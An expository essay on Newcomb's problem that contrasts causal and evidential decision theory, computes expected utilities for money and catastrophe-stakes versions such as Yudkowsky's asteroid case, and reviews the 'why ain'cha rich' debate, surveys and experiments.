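# Causal decision theory and Newcomb's problem when the stakes are catastrophic

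## Newcomb's problem and two ways to compute expected utility

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. The agent may take either a closed box alone or the closed box and a small prize in plain view. A forecaster with an excellent record has already put a large prize in the closed box if it expected the agent to leave the small prize, and otherwise has left the box empty. Philosophers disagree about what the agent should do, and this disagreement underlies two rival theories of rational choice. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent weighs what its act would cause, while under evidential decision theory (EDT), it weighs what its act is evidence for. The usual prizes are a thousand and a million dollars, but the same reasoning applies when the closed box may hold something like the survival of humanity. The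 problem also bears on whether an agent that reasons causally should replace its own way of deciding.

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, according to Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts that the mathematician David Kruskal passed it on to the philosopher Robert Nozick at a cocktail party. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in an article, *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). He asked readers to imagine having "enormous confidence" in a being's power to predict their choices, and suggested that the being might be a friendly visitor from a more advanced planet.

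### The order of events

The being, now usually called the Predictor, acts first. In Schwarz's textbook, it scans the agent's brain the night before, without the agent knowing at the time. It uses the scan to forecast whether the agent will take only box B, which is opaque (one-boxing), or both boxes (two-boxing). It puts M = $1,000,000 in box B if it forecasts one-boxing and nothing if it forecasts two-boxing. Box A visibly holds T = $1,000 in either case. The Predictor then leaves, and the agent chooses, knowing the rules and the Predictor's record but not the forecast. Nothing the agent does at this stage can change what is in box B.

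| | Box B full (Predictor forecast one-boxing) | Box B empty (Predictor forecast two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick closed one loophole by stipulating that the Predictor leaves box B empty if it expects the agent to choose at random. He did not give a number for the Predictor's reliability, but later writers do. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) assume 90% in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schwarz assumes 95%, and MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) assume 99% in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*.

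Let p be the probability that the Predictor forecast a given act, supposing that the agent performs it. This can differ from the share of forecasts that come true, a point that Schmidtz and Wright credit to the philosopher Isaac Levi. Suppose a Predictor forecasts two-boxing for 900 people and one-boxing for 100, and nine in ten people in each group do what it forecast. Then 90% of the forecasts are right, but 180 people one-box, 90 from each group, and only half of them find the million. The calculations below use p and assume that it is the same for both acts.

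### Utility, credence and the two formulas

Comparing the options numerically requires the agent's utilities and credences. The utility of an outcome measures how much the agent wants it. Writers on Newcomb's problem usually assume that the agent cares only about money and that every dollar adds the same utility, so dollar amounts can stand in for utilities. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Let q be the agent's credence that box B is full.

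An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each. The philosopher Michael Titelbaum gives the example of shares in a company that is about to announce its earnings. The shares will sell at $100 if the news is good and at $10 if it is bad. An agent with credence 0.4 in good news would value a share at 0.4 × $100 + 0.6 × $10 = $46. This is the average price such shares would fetch over a long run of similar purchases, although no share will sell at $46.

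The credences often have to vary with the act. In Schwarz's textbook, a student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that she would have more fun not studying in either case, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as equally likely whatever she does. Suppose her credence in passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. Suppose also that if she studies, her utility is 1 for passing and −8 for failing, and if she does not, it is 5 for passing and −2 for failing. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

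No one in the debate disputes this. But studying both makes a pass more likely and is evidence that she will pass. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, one-boxing is evidence that the box is full but has no effect on whether it is.

The evidential formula uses the agent's credence in each state of the world S on the supposition that it performs act A:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

Here P(S | A) is the credence in S given A, U is utility, and Σ means that one adds up the products for all the states. With p = 0.99, an agent that supposes it will one-box has credence 0.99 that box B is full. If it supposes that it will two-box, that credence is 0.01. So:

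- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An evidential agent therefore takes box B alone. It does not need anything like 99% accuracy to do so. In general, one-boxing has the higher evidential value when

pM > (1 − p)(M + T) + pT

The right-hand side simplifies to (1 − p)M + T, so the condition becomes (2p − 1)M > T, or

p > 1/2 + T/(2M)

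For the standard prizes, the threshold is an accuracy of 0.5005, where both options have an expected value of $500,500. Above that, an evidential agent prefers one box, so the Predictor need only be slightly better than a coin toss.

CDT has the agent hold fixed whatever its act cannot influence. The contents of box B are among those things, so the credence that the box is full is the same number, q, in the evaluation of both acts:

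- One-boxing: q × M
- Two-boxing: q × (M + T) + (1 − q) × T = q × M + T

Two-boxing comes out ahead by T ($1,000) for any q from 0 to 1. The Predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Paul Weirich, following Howard Sobel, maintains that this holds even when the prediction is certain to be right. An agent that takes one box and finds the million would still have gotten $1,000 more by taking both.

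Which q the agent should use is open to question, because an agent that notices it is leaning towards two boxes has reason to think the Predictor noticed too. Suppose it therefore lowers q to 0.01. Two-boxing is then worth $11,000 to it and one-boxing $10,000, so its choice doesn't change. An evidential agent also values two-boxing at $11,000, so a committed two-boxer should expect the same amount on either theory. The theories differ on what the two-boxer would get by switching to one box, which is $990,000 on the evidential calculation and $10,000 on the causal one.

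### Dominance and what it needs

One can reach the causal verdict without calculating expected utility. An option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some. In the table above, two-boxing is better by $1,000 in each column, so it dominates one-boxing, and the agent does not need to know which column is the actual one.

Schwarz's textbook illustrates the argument with a friend who has looked inside box B and will signal which option would pay the agent more. The friend signals for both boxes whether box B is empty or full, so the agent knows the advice in advance and can follow it even if there is no friend. An exercise in the same book shows how EDT conflicts with this reasoning. The Predictor threatens to reveal the contents of box B before the choice unless the agent pays £100,000. An evidential agent pays. If it saw the contents, it would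 take both boxes whatever they were, and the Predictor would probably have foreseen this. With the amounts in dollars and p = 0.99, the agent could then expect only about $11,000, compared with $890,000 if it pays to stay ignorant. A causal theorist will find it strange to pay so much to avoid free information, though an evidential theorist can answer that the price is good value.

The student's bad argument against studying also had the form of a dominance argument. Dominance reasoning therefore requires that the states not depend on the act, but "depend" has at least two relevant senses. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if supposing the act does not change one's credence in the state. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on whether the state obtains. Passing the exam depends on studying in both senses, which is why everyone rejects the student's reasoning.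 Whether box B is full depends on one-boxing only in the probabilistic sense.

One can also divide up the possibilities differently, as Schmidtz and Wright do, by asking whether the Predictor is correct or mistaken:

| | Predictor correct | Predictor mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither option dominates, and with 99% credence in the left-hand column, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for two-boxing. These states are probabilistically independent of the agent's act, since the Predictor is right 99% of the time whichever act the agent performs. But they are not causally independent of it, because the forecast has already been made and the agent's choice determines whether it is correct. The reverse is true of the full-or-empty table. Each side can therefore accuse the other of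 repeating the student's error, and choosing between the tables requires a prior view about which kind of independence matters.

When Nozick returned to the problem in Scientific American (1974), he reported that many readers had written in to take the evidential side, objecting that dominance assumes probabilistic independence, which is missing here. His own argument for the importance of influence rested on a case that Schmidtz and Wright retell. Joe knows that his father is either Stu, who died of a heritable disease, or Tom, who did not have it. The disease is genetically linked to a leaning towards academic work. Joe would prefer to be an academic, but notices that choosing athletics would be evidence that Tom is his father and that he will stay healthy. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career for that reason, since nothing Joe does can change who his father is.

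The case is what writers now call a Newcomb-style problem, in which an act is evidence about a fact that matters but that the act cannot cause. Schwarz's textbook gives another, based on the tobacco industry's old suggestion that a gene causes both smoking and cancer while smoking itself is harmless. If smoking has a utility of 1 and cancer a utility of −10, and the agent's credence in cancer is 0.8 given that it smokes and 0.2 given that it abstains, then EDT, applied directly, assigns −7 to smoking and −2 to abstaining. The agent therefore abstains from something it is sure does no harm. This looks like the wrong answer, and causal theorists have emphasized this as an objection to EDT. Defenders of EDT reply with an argument often called the tickle defence. The gene would presumably work by giving people a desire to smoke, and an agent that already feels the desire learns nothing more about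 its genes by smoking. It is less clear how far this reply extends to Newcomb's own problem, since the Predictor's stipulated accuracy is supposed to hold whatever the agent knows about itself.

The same structure arises with correlated agents, whose choices tend to match because they reason alike. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects in separate cells each decide whether to confess. In Schwarz's version, a suspect who confesses serves five years if the partner also confesses and none if the partner stays silent. A suspect who stays silent serves eight years if the partner confesses and one if the partner also stays silent. Confessing dominates, but if a suspect is 80% confident that the partner will choose as she does, the evidential expectation is 2.4 years for silence and 4 years for confession, so EDT favours silence. The partner's choice corresponds to the contents of box B.

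### What a causal theorist means by "if"

Nozick identified a conflict, and a causal theory of expected utility came somewhat later. The standard theory among philosophers at the time was Richard Jeffrey's, which uses the credence in each state given the act. Schmidtz and Wright stress how much this improved on Leonard Savage's earlier framework, which gives each state one probability regardless of the act and so makes a case like the student's hard to represent. Nozick noticed that a conditional credence can also mislead if the link between act and state is merely evidential.

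As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry tells the history, Robert Stalnaker suggested a repair in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. In place of the credence in S given A, one uses the credence in a conditional, "if the agent were to do A, then S would hold". Writing A > S for that conditional, the formula becomes

EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A and S)

Because the choice does not affect the forecast, the conditionals "if I were to take one box, box B would be full" and "if I were to take both boxes, box B would be full" each get the same credence, q, as the statement that box B is full. Maximizing expected utility now agrees with dominance.

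Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea and published it in 1978. They distinguished an act's value, V, from its utility, U. V uses conditional credences and measures how welcome the news of the act would be. U uses credences in conditionals and measures how effectively the act serves the agent's ends. One-boxing has the higher V because learning that one will one-box is excellent news. Two-boxing has the higher U, which Gibbard and Harper argued is the genuine expected utility.

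The repair works only if the conditionals are read the right way, and English allows more than one reading. Someone might say of a reliable Predictor, "if I were to take both boxes, it would have foreseen that and left box B empty". In *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, Dorst argues that Gibbard and Harper's version agrees with EDT under a plausible interpretation. Chance raises a separate difficulty. If nobody tosses a coin, it may be neither true that it would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails, so the credences in the conditionals need not add up to 1.

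Lewis's theory does without such conditionals. In *Causal decision theory* (1981) he held that Newcomb's problem and similar cases call for causal distinctions, which the simpler non-causal theory lacks. His method begins with what he called dependency hypotheses, each a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present acts. If K stands for such a hypothesis, the formula is

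EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A)

Only two hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem: whatever the agent does, box B is full, or whatever the agent does, it is empty. The agent's credences in them are q and 1 − q, and the sums are the same as those computed earlier. Because the states now include the causal assumptions, the credences can be ordinary ones that do not vary with the act. Brian Skyrms had reached a closely related formula shortly before, and Lewis thought the competing versions had more in common than their proponents supposed. The versions give the same verdict in Newcomb's problem.

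Causal graphs give a more mechanical way to define the causal "if". Each point in the graph is a variable, and each arrow is a direct causal influence. MacDermott and colleagues draw Newcomb's problem with the agent's predisposition at the top. One arrow runs from the predisposition to the decision and another to the prediction. The decision and the prediction each have an arrow to the payoff. They have no arrow between them, and they match because they share a cause.

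An evidential agent conditions on its decision, which is to say that it treats the decision as something it has learned. Learning that it one-boxes tells it about its predisposition, the predisposition tells it about the prediction, and the prediction tells it about the payoff. The information travels up one arrow and down the others. A causal agent instead performs what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls an intervention, which he writes do(D = d). It imagines setting the decision D to the value d from outside the system, and it deletes the arrow that ran into D from the predisposition. After the deletion D carries no information about the prediction. The only route left from decision to payoff is the direct one, and that route is worth the $1,000 in box A. (In functional decision theory the intervention falls on the agent's decision rule, further up the graph.)

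The two operations require different data. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we can estimate the evidential quantity just by observing similar agents who face the boxes and recording what they do and what they get. Estimating the causal quantity would require a randomized trial, in which an experimenter assigns people to take one box or two in a way that the Predictor could not have foreseen. In a large trial, box B would be full about equally often in both groups, so the two-boxers would leave with $1,000 more on average. Among people choosing for themselves, nearly all the millionaires would be one-boxers, which is why people have long complained that causal agents end up poorer. Both sets of figures would be accurate, and the dispute is about which set someone facing the boxes should use.

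### How opinion divides

Nozick found that his friends and students split almost evenly. In a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, he remarked that nearly everyone found the answer obvious and thought the opposing half was "just being silly". Professional philosophers were still divided half a century later. PhilPapers, a database of philosophical research, surveyed academic philosophers in 2020. Of the 1,071 who answered this question, 31% accepted or leaned towards one box, 39% accepted or leaned towards two, and 31% gave some other answer, such as being undecided, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because a few people endorsed more than one option. A further 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

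Specialists are far less divided. The survey included only 48 decision theorists, of whom 21% (about ten people) favoured one box and 73% (about thirty-five) favoured two. They may favour two boxes more than other respondents do because close study of the arguments tends to lead people to that choice, or because people already drawn to causal reasoning are more likely to take up decision theory. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

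## What a very large payoff changes and what it leaves the same

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defends one-boxing, replaced the money with lives. The Predictor works as before and has been right 100 times out of 100. In one version, the agent's daughter has a disease that kills 90% of patients. Box A holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and box B may hold a serum with a 95% chance. In another version, an asteroid is heading for Earth. Box A holds a deflector that works 10% of the time, and box B may hold one that always works.

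Yudkowsky suspected that defenders of two-boxing have grown "numb to philosophical dilemmas". He thought it was easy to call two-boxing reasonable when no money is actually in front of you. He asked whether someone who absolutely had to win would be tempted to take only box B, and would wish that this were the reasonable choice. He argued that anyone who felt this way should revise their idea of what is reasonable. The argument draws on his principle that rational agents win, but the cases also appeal to the reader's reaction. He conceded that none of this was a knockdown criticism of CDT.

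### The asteroid case in numbers

Let the Earth's survival have a utility of 1 and its destruction a utility of 0. The expected utility of an option is then the chance of survival. Suppose that an agent that takes both boxes may use both deflectors.

| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | 1 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1 | 0.1 |

In the money version, two-boxing paid $1,000 more whether box B was full or empty. Here it is better if box B is empty, but if box B holds the deflector that always works, the weak one adds nothing and the options are equally good. Two-boxing therefore still dominates, but only weakly.

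A causal agent holds its credence q that box B is full fixed for both acts:

- One-boxing: q
- Two-boxing: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.1 = q + 0.1(1 − q)

The advantage of two-boxing is 0.1(1 − q), so it now depends on what the agent believes about the box. An agent that trusts a 99% accurate Predictor and expects to take both boxes has a q of 0.01. It puts the chance of survival at 0.109 if it takes both boxes and 0.01 if it takes one, so by its estimate, one-boxing means giving up a 9.9% chance of saving the Earth.

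An agent that expects to one-box has a q of 0.99, so picking up the second deflector would add only a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of survival. If q is exactly 1, the second deflector adds nothing and CDT permits either act. An agent that was certain it would one-box, and certain that the Predictor had foreseen this, could therefore leave box A behind without violating CDT, but with the slightest doubt about box B it would again prefer to take both deflectors. In the money version, even an agent with that certainty would give up $1,000 by leaving box A.

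An evidential agent lets its credence vary with the act. At p = 0.99:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109

In general it takes one box when p > (1 − p) + 0.1p, which means when p is greater than about 0.526.

The stakes for a theory are the difference in expected value between the option it recommends and the other option. At p = 0.99, the stakes for EDT are 0.99 − 0.109 = 0.881. For CDT they are 0.099, if the agent expects to two-box. With eight billion people alive, that is about seven billion expected lives for EDT and 790 million for CDT, so a mistake is terrible whichever theory is right. The two mistakes are also closer in size than they are with the standard prizes. There, an evidential agent thinks two-boxing costs $979,000 and a causal agent thinks one-boxing costs $1,000, a ratio of almost a thousand to one. In the asteroid case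 the ratio is about nine to one, which matters to anyone who is unsure which theory to follow.

The serum case is similar, though the post does not say whether the daughter may take both serums. Suppose she may, the serums work independently, and the cure rates apply to the 90% of cases that would otherwise be fatal. Her chance of survival is then 0.1 with no serum, 0.28 with the weak one, 0.955 with the strong one and 0.964 with both. Two-boxing is again better whether box B is full or empty, but it adds only 0.009 if the box is full, compared with 0.18 if it is empty. At p = 0.99, the evidential values are about 0.946 for taking only box B and 0.287 for taking both boxes. A causal parent who expects to two-box agrees that taking both gives the child a 28.7% chance, and thinks that taking only box B would cut it to 10.9%.

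### Three meanings of "higher stakes"

Raising the stakes can mean multiplying every payoff by the same number, changing the ratio between the prizes, or replacing money with lives. The asteroid case combines all three.

**Multiplying every payoff.** If both prizes become a billion times larger, no comparison of expected utilities changes. The same holds for any change from a utility U to αU + β, where α is a positive number and β is any number, because the credences used to evaluate an act add up to 1:

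Σ P × (αU + β) = α × (Σ P × U) + β

Each option's expected utility is stretched and shifted in the same way, so the order of the options stays the same. This holds for both the evidential agent's credences and the causal agent's. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, proves the converse that two utility functions can represent the same preferences in this way only if one is such a transformation of the other. The size of the unit therefore doesn't affect the decision. Depending on the scale, the survival of the Earth could have a utility of 1, eight billion, or 10⁵⁰, and the evidential threshold in the asteroid case would still be 0.526.

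The size of a payoff matters when the agent compares it with something outside the boxes. The agent has more reason to spend another hour thinking, or to pay for a closer look at the Predictor's record, if an asteroid threatens the Earth than if a million dollars is at stake. The choice between one box and two involves no such comparison.

Infinite values would be an exception. If survival had infinite value, every option with some chance of survival would have infinite expected utility, and neither the evidential nor the causal formula could rank a 99% chance above a 10.9% chance. Infinite values therefore would not favor one-boxing.

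**Changing the ratio of the prizes** does affect EDT. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), David Lewis wrote EDT's accuracy threshold for one-boxing, 1/2 + T/(2M), as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. He let the Predictor's accuracy differ between the two acts and applied the threshold to the average. He thought the 0.5005 needed for the standard prizes "not a very high standard of reliability", although he favoured taking the thousand however reliable the prediction was. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses structural equations to reach the corresponding result that making M large enough relative to T turns an evidential agent, but never a causal agent, into a one-boxer.

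Lewis's formula assumes the two prizes add up, as money does. On that assumption, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) gives a threshold of 0.55 for a ratio of 10 to 1. The asteroid case has the same ratio but a slightly lower threshold, because a two-boxer who finds the perfect deflector gains nothing from the other deflector.

| Box A | Box B, if full | Ratio | Accuracy above which an evidential agent takes one box |
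|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,000,000 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.5000005 |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.5005 |
| $100,000 | $1,000,000 | 10 to 1 | 0.55 |
| $900,000 | $1,000,000 | 10 to 9 | 0.95 |
| Deflector, 10% | Deflector, 100% | 10 to 1 | 0.526 |
| Serum, 20% | Serum, 95% | 4.75 to 1 | 0.561 |

People do seem to respond to the ratio. According to Slate, Nozick observed that even resolute two-boxers switch to one box if box A holds only $1, and that all but the most diehard one-boxers switch to two if it holds $900,000. The one-boxers' switch is consistent with EDT, provided they think the Predictor is less than 95% accurate. The two-boxers' switch is harder to reconcile with CDT, since taking both boxes would still leave a causal agent a dollar better off. Nozick inferred that nobody is completely confident in either argument. Some two-boxers may also switch because they do not care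 about a dollar.

The Predictor's accuracy also seems to affect people's reactions, though it is less clear how. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the Predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal favours two-boxing in such cases but thinks many people would take only one box. At that accuracy, an evidential agent values one-boxing at $600,000 and two-boxing at $401,000, so if Nozick was right, people would not be following EDT.

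A second million dollars usually improves a person's life less than the first. If money loses value in this way, the large prize is worth less than a thousand times the small one, so Lewis allowed that r, the ratio of the small prize's value to the large one's, might be somewhat higher than 0.001. Most writers set this complication aside, as *Two-boxing is irrational* does in its defence of one-boxing. Neal points out that one can always adjust the dollar amounts until the differences in utility have the intended ratios.

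The correction is small in any case. Suppose an agent has $50,000 and each doubling of its wealth adds the same amount of utility. Gaining $1,000 then adds ln(1.02), or about 0.020, and gaining $1,000,000 adds ln(21), or about 3.04. The ratio of the larger gain to the smaller falls from 1,000:1 to about 154:1, but the evidential threshold rises only to about 0.502.

In the asteroid case the question of diminishing returns does not come up. There are only two final outcomes, survival and destruction, and any two numbers that put survival higher are a stretched and shifted version of 1 and 0. An agent that cares only about whether the Earth survives must rank its options by the chance of survival. Diminishing returns could return if a deflector might save some people and not others, since the agent would then have to decide how the value of lives adds up. (Yudkowsky reports that he values life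 without any upper bound.)

Replacing money with lives removes the small discount that diminishing marginal utility puts on the large prize. But in the asteroid case the large prize is worth only 10 times as much as the small one, compared with 1,000 times in the original, or 154 times for the agent with $50,000. On the payoffs alone, the asteroid case therefore supports one-boxing less strongly than the original does. If readers feel a stronger pull towards box B, something other than the payoffs must be the cause.

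### What the temptation is evidence of

A defender of the asteroid case can say that its purpose is to make people consider what they would actually do, and that the size of the payoffs matters only for that. A person who discusses Newcomb's problem over money risks nothing by giving the wrong answer, and may enjoy giving the one that sounds more sophisticated. The thought of a dying daughter takes away that enjoyment. On this view, people who then find that they would take box B alone have learned that they do not fully believe the argument for taking both, just as a large wager can reveal that someone was less confident than they sounded. It even helps the defender that multiplying the payoffs leaves every ranking unchanged. A two-boxer cannot reply that causal reasoning is fine for small sums and unsuitable for large ones, because CDT leaves no room for that distinction.

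Yudkowsky did something similar with the Prisoner's Dilemma in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008). In the usual story, people have to pretend that they care nothing for the other prisoner, and he argued that they cannot do this. The prison terms in the table are therefore a poor guide to how much the players want each outcome. In his version, four billion people have a fatal disease, and humanity must share the cure with a machine that wants only to make paperclips. If both sides cooperate, two billion people live and the machine gains two paperclips. If both defect, one billion live and it gains one. If only humanity defects, three billion live and the machine gains nothing; if only the machine defects, nobody is saved and it gains three. The logical structure is the same as in the ordinary dilemma, but readers now actually want the outcomes in the order that the table requires. In the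 comments, he compared merely telling people that the numbers stand for utilities to telling a jury to ignore hindsight.

This is a good reason to use vivid examples, and the best support for taking the reaction to the asteroid seriously, but it also makes that reaction harder to rely on. In the paperclip version, the lives at stake make defection, the counterpart of two-boxing, feel more justified, and Yudkowsky chose the numbers to produce indignation at the thought of sacrificing a billion people for two paperclips. In the asteroid case, the lives are supposed to make one-boxing more attractive. The stories differ in other ways too, since the paperclip version removes sympathy for the other player and has a ratio of only 2 to 1, which gives an evidential threshold of 0.75. Still, vividness evidently strengthens whichever consideration the story makes prominent, rather than favouring one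 side of the dispute.

One could retell the asteroid story to suit a causal theorist. Box B is on the ground, and it is empty. Beside it, box A contains the only working deflector on Earth, which has a one in ten chance of saving everybody. The agent leaves it there in order to be the sort of agent for whom the Predictor would have left something better. Many readers would presumably find this appalling, although the facts are the same as in the original telling. The retelling shifts attention from the perfect deflector that might be in box B, which Yudkowsky's wording emphasizes, to the weak one that is certainly in box A.

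Experiments with money suggest that shifts of attention like this can have large effects. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two online studies in which people could accept or refuse $1,000, and a machine had already paid a million into their account if it had predicted refusal. In the first study, 84.8% refused the thousand, which amounts to one-boxing. In the second, only 33.7% did, although the prizes were the same. The second study added a sentence about how the machine collected its information before the show, used a different recruitment site, and asked comprehension questions about all four outcomes instead of only the two in which the machine was right. The researchers suspect that the questions mattered most, because thinking about a mistaken prediction makes people notice that the money is either there or not. Both samples were small (99 and 92 people),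 since about 70% of participants failed the instruction, attention or comprehension checks.

People are also drawn to one-boxing when the prizes are small. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran a paid version with $1 in box A and either $3 or nothing in box B. When they told participants that an AI had predicted their choice, 41% took one box in one study and between 42% and 45% did in a larger one. When a random device determined what was in box B, 26% and 15% did, respectively, although one-boxing then just gave up a dollar. Participants in the larger study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, with no significant difference between one-boxers and two-boxers. With these prizes, EDT favors one-boxing only if the predictor's accuracy is above two-thirds. At 62%, one-boxing has an evidential expected value of $1.86 and two-boxing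 $2.14, so an evidential agent with the average belief would have taken both boxes. Many of the one-boxers were probably responding to the idea of having been predicted, without weighing the prizes as EDT requires.

Neither experiment increased the prizes while keeping their ratio and the wording the same, so neither can show how much the size of the catastrophe affects people's inclinations. The results do show that a strong inclination towards one box can arise when three dollars are at stake, and that it can weaken greatly when people consider the outcomes in which the Predictor errs. That makes it risky to treat the inclination as insight into rational choice. Doubt about the setup may also contribute to it. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no influence on the contents, but they think that someone who cannot rule out such influence has reason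 to take one.

Being far-fetched is not a good enough reason to dismiss the asteroid case, though. Lewis considered the view that we should not rely on intuitions about "goofball cases" that are unlike real decisions. He replied that Prisoner's Dilemmas are common in real life and have the same structure as Newcomb's problem. His reply does not show that any particular intuition is reliable, but it does mean that both sides need to address the case.

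Doubt about the Predictor can also push the other way. One reader commented under Yudkowsky's post that, without proof of the Predictor's reliability, they would be more likely to take both boxes if the world were at stake. They might risk $1,000 to find out whether such a being could really predict them, but not a thousand lives. An evidential agent can make sense of this. Let c be its credence that the Predictor is genuine and 99% accurate, and suppose that otherwise the whole thing is a hoax and box B is empty. In the asteroid case:

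- One-boxing: 0.99c
- Two-boxing: 0.109c + 0.1(1 − c) = 0.1 + 0.009c

One-boxing is better only if c, the agent's credence that the Predictor is genuine, is above about 10%. With the standard prizes, the threshold is about 0.1%. An evidential agent with a credence of 5% would therefore take one box when the prize is money, but both boxes when the Earth is at stake.

Yudkowsky hoped to provoke a switch in the opposite direction, from taking two boxes for the money to taking one for the Earth. Neither theory supports this switch. A causal agent that takes both boxes for the money also takes both for the Earth, unless it is certain that box B is full. An evidential agent takes one box for the Earth only if it puts the predictor's accuracy above 0.526, which also exceeds the 0.5005 needed to take one box for the money. People who feel themselves switch therefore have to give up one of their two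 answers. Yudkowsky would have them take only one box for the money. A causal theorist would have them take both boxes for the Earth, because the weak deflector is the Earth's only chance if box B is empty.

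## The argument that two-boxers lose, and the causal reply

One-boxers also have an argument that does not rely on how anyone feels about an asteroid. It starts from what people leave with, and two-boxers have long heard it as a taunt: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? It has three premises:

1. One-boxers foreseeably do better on average, and anyone can work this out before choosing.
2. The Predictor responds only to what a person is going to choose. The reasoning behind the choice makes no difference to it.
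3. A rational way of choosing should not foreseeably do worse than a rival way.

The conclusion is that two-boxing is irrational and that CDT, which requires it, is false.

Nobody disputes the averages, which follow from the description of the problem. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a shorter version of the argument by the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. They hold that if everyone knows that the strategy CDT counts as irrational will do better on average, then it is rational to play that strategy.

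The premise about the Predictor is meant to exclude rigged contests. In *Why ain’cha rich?*, Schwarz imagines a dinner at which guests with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while guests with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but this is no evidence for their theory. Yudkowsky argued in *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality* that the Predictor differs from such a host, since it fills box B for anyone it expects to take only box B, however they reach that choice. A powerful being might instead reward people for having a certain gene, whatever they chose. Or it might reward only those who list their options in English and take the last one alphabetically, and not those who make the same choice for another reason. Losers in those games could fairly complain.

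Yudkowsky supported the third premise with the slogan that "rational agents should WIN", where winning means achieving whatever the agent cares about, including the happiness of others. He would start with the agents who leave with the most money and work out from them what is reasonable. He also proposed that one should never claim to be more rational than someone while envying only their choice. Two-boxers seem to fail this test. He thought they are also in an odd position while they deliberate, because they should badly want to find a convincing argument for one-boxing. Anyone convinced by such an argument would take only box B and find it full. People ordinarily deliberate to discover which option is best, not to talk themselves into a particular one.

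### The riches were reserved for the irrational

Gibbard and Harper replied that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then irrationality will be richly rewarded. Lewis similarly argued in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had any choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to say that the Predictor "pre-rewards" one-boxing, so that nobody would think the choice causes the reward.

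Strictly, the Predictor responds to its own forecast of the agent's choice, so the premise that it responds only to choices is inexact. If the forecast is wrong, a one-boxer gets nothing and a two-boxer gets $1,001,000. Since the forecast comes from a scan of the agent's brain, one can describe the Predictor as rewarding a brain state that usually precedes one-boxing, which makes it more like the being that rewards a gene.

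In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells develops this reply with a case he calls Bluecomb. The day before each choice, an observer looks at the agent and puts a million dollars in the opaque box if it judges the agent's eyes to be blue. Blue-eyed Blue takes one box every month, and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue becomes far richer because of eye colour, but no one would infer that Blue chooses better, since Blue leaves $1,000 behind each time. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's Predictor looks for a neural property, E, that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. In his view, E explains the wealth of one-boxers just as blue eyes explain Blue's.

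One-boxers can accept all of this about Bluecomb and deny that it applies to Newcomb's problem. People know the colour of their eyes, so an agent in Bluecomb learns nothing about the box from its own choice, and even an evidential agent takes both boxes. In Newcomb's problem the agent has no independent way to check whether it has E. Thinking differently about decision theory also can't give anyone blue eyes, but a person who thinks differently about it may well have a different brain scan. A causal theorist will answer that thinking differently now cannot change last night's scan.

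### What Rachel envies

The philosopher James Joyce discusses envy in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), in a dialogue that *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* quotes at length. A psychologist has put $1,000,000 in a person's account if he expected that person to refuse an offer of $1,000. Irene refuses the $1,000 and is rich. She asks Rachel, who took the $1,000, why she isn't rich too. Rachel replies that she knew she was not the type the psychologist expects to refuse. She took the $1,000 because it was the most she was going to get whatever she did.

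Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel admits that she does, and Irene thinks this settles the argument. Joyce replies that Rachel wishes she had Irene's options but does not endorse Irene's choice. Rachel can consistently wish to be the refusing type while believing that people of either type should take the $1,000.

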